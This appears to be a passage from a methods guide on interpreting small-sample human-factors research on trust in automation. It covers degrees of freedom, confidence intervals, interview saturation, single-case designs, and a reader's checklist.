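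The degrees of freedom show which of the study's results depend on the number of people and which on repeated observations. The link between general readiness and later trust ratings has 15 degrees of freedom, two fewer than the number of aviators. Its slope is 1.38 (p = .047), with a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 2.74, so the link may be strong or close to zero. The finding that aviators kept automation running longer when they had switched it on themselves has 267 degrees of freedom. It draws on 272 observations, from 17 aviators doing four tasks in each of four trials, and mostly compares each aviator's own observations with one another. This result is much more secure (p < .001), but it doesn't show that choosing the automation caused the longer use, because aviators may have switched it on themselves in the tasks where they needed it for longest.

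In the same study, the two aviators who played video games for 5 to 15 hours a week scored 5.8 points higher than those who played less (p < .05). A statistically significant result can mean very little when one group has only two people. Ranes and colleagues advise caution about this result, and a reader can safely ignore it.

The lack of a difference between 70% and 90% accuracy should also be read cautiously. The researchers suggest that aviators considered both "good enough". That is possible, but they didn't specify beforehand the smallest difference in use that would matter, so they can't conclude that the aviators treated the two alike. Two five-minute trials at each level may have been too short for anyone to learn how accurate the automation was.

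### What 15 interviews can establish

Statistical power and confidence intervals don't apply to interviews in the same way, since an interviewer usually wants to learn how people think rather than estimate an average. But some claims from interviews are implicitly about numbers.

Researchers often justify the size of an interview study by saturation, the point at which further interviews produce nothing new. Suppose one pilot in ten has a particular worry about a system and would mention it if interviewed. The chance that at least one of 15 randomly chosen pilots mentions it is 1 − 0.9^15, or 79%. The chance is 96% for a worry shared by one pilot in five, and 54% for one shared by one in twenty. Fifteen interviews will therefore reveal most of the common views and about half of the rare ones. In safety research the rare ones may matter most, because a single pilot's misunderstanding can cause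 a crash.

Claims of saturation also tend to rest on a few consecutive interviews that produced nothing new. After three such interviews, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance that the next one will produce something new is 63% (1 − 0.05^(1/3)). After ten, it is 26%. Saturation always depends on who was interviewed and what they were asked. The 15 test pilots who had flown the F-16's collision avoidance system had all worked on the same programme, so a sixteenth might well have had nothing to add. But interviewing more of them wouldn't have revealed that some units flew with the system switched off, which researchers learnt only when they visited operational squadrons.

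Percentages from interviews deserve little weight. Three of those 15 test pilots said the system would change how they flew, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 48% for test pilots in general. Even this range assumes that the pilots were a random sample and that all of them considered the question. In a loosely structured interview, a pilot who doesn't mention a change may have made one and not thought of it.

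Interviews are better suited to analytic generalisation, which means generalising to a theory instead of a population. Lyons and colleagues concluded from interviewing test pilots that the pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. This doesn't show how many other pilots would agree, but it supports the explanation that people will accept a machine taking control from them if it almost never does so needlessly. If that is right, drivers should switch off an automatic brake that often stops for shadows and keep one that seldom does. If they don't, the explanation must be narrowed or replaced. Because the theory can be tested in each new setting, the number of people interviewed in the first one matters less than whether the researchers looked for cases that didn't fit.

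A single case can refute a universal claim. If someone holds that pilots trust an automatic system only after it has taken over for them, one pilot who trusts it because it rescued a colleague disproves that. Fifteen careful interviews can also show that a misunderstanding exists and how someone arrived at it, and can supply the wording for a survey question. A survey is needed to learn how many pilots share the misunderstanding, and an experiment to learn whether a new display would correct it.

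### When a few people are enough

Some of the most durable findings in psychology come from studies of very few people. In *Small is beautiful*, Smith and Little (2018) cite Hermann Ebbinghaus, who worked out how memory fades by repeatedly testing himself in the nineteenth century, and vision research, where articles often report on two or three observers. These areas don't seem to have more failed replications than others. Smith and Little argue that this is because each observer goes through so many trials that he or she amounts to a complete experiment, so three observers who show the same pattern count as three successful replications.

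Smith and Little illustrate the advantage with simulated data from four people, each completing 400 trials in every condition. When only some of the four have an effect, testing each person separately detects it more than 90% of the time in those who have it. The usual test on the group's average does well if all four have the effect, but its power drops to about 30% once some don't. The average can hide a split that individual results would make obvious. With 12 people, Smith and Little would regard an effect in ten of them as a fairly replicable finding, and the other two as a puzzle worth pursuing.

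This argument depends on the number of trials. Suppose a controller in a simulator complies with 90% of alerts from an accurate aid and 80% from an inaccurate one. After 400 alerts from each, the standard error of the difference is √((0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ 400), or 2.5 percentage points, so the ten-point gap is clear for this one controller. After 24 alerts from each, the standard error is about ten points, as large as the gap. A study of twelve controllers could therefore support a conclusion like Smith and Little's with 400 alerts per condition, but with 24 it would have to rely on the controllers' average.

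Smith and Little name three situations in which researchers should recruit more people instead: when they want to estimate a figure for a population, when observing the phenomenon changes it, and when each person can provide only limited data. Much research on trust falls under at least one of these. Asking people to rate their trust may make them think about it when they otherwise wouldn't, each failure changes how they treat the next alert, and each person experiences a first failure only once. Compliance with routine alerts is better suited to a small study, as are eye movements, which an eye tracker can record thousands of times an hour without asking any questions. Experts also suit small studies, because people vary most when a task is new to them and a licensed controller already has experience, at least if the researchers give her the work she knows.

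*How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* argues that a rare population or an expensive method doesn't excuse low power, because an underpowered study will mostly miss true effects and will overstate those it finds. This is correct about studies that are published on their own and judged by whether p is below .05, but it is less convincing as a reason not to study reactor operators. Presenting results from eight crews as conclusive would be harmful, but they can contribute to a later pooled analysis if the researchers report every crew's results, whatever the p-value, and if others use the same scenarios and measures.

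### A checklist for the reader

- Count the people or crews, not the ratings, and see whether the degrees of freedom match.
- Find the 95% interval or calculate it from the average and the standard deviation. Ask what a designer would do if the truth lay at either end.
- If the researchers report no effect, look for the smallest effect they would have cared about, and check that they chose it before they had the data.
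- If they report a significant effect, work out the smallest one that could have reached significance. When the reported effect is only a little larger, expect the true one to be smaller.
- Count how many outcomes and subgroups they tested, and how many people were in the smallest subgroup.
- Replace "none of them" with the upper limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n).
- Take explanations and possibilities from interviews, and leave the percentages.
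- Recalculate at least one p-value.
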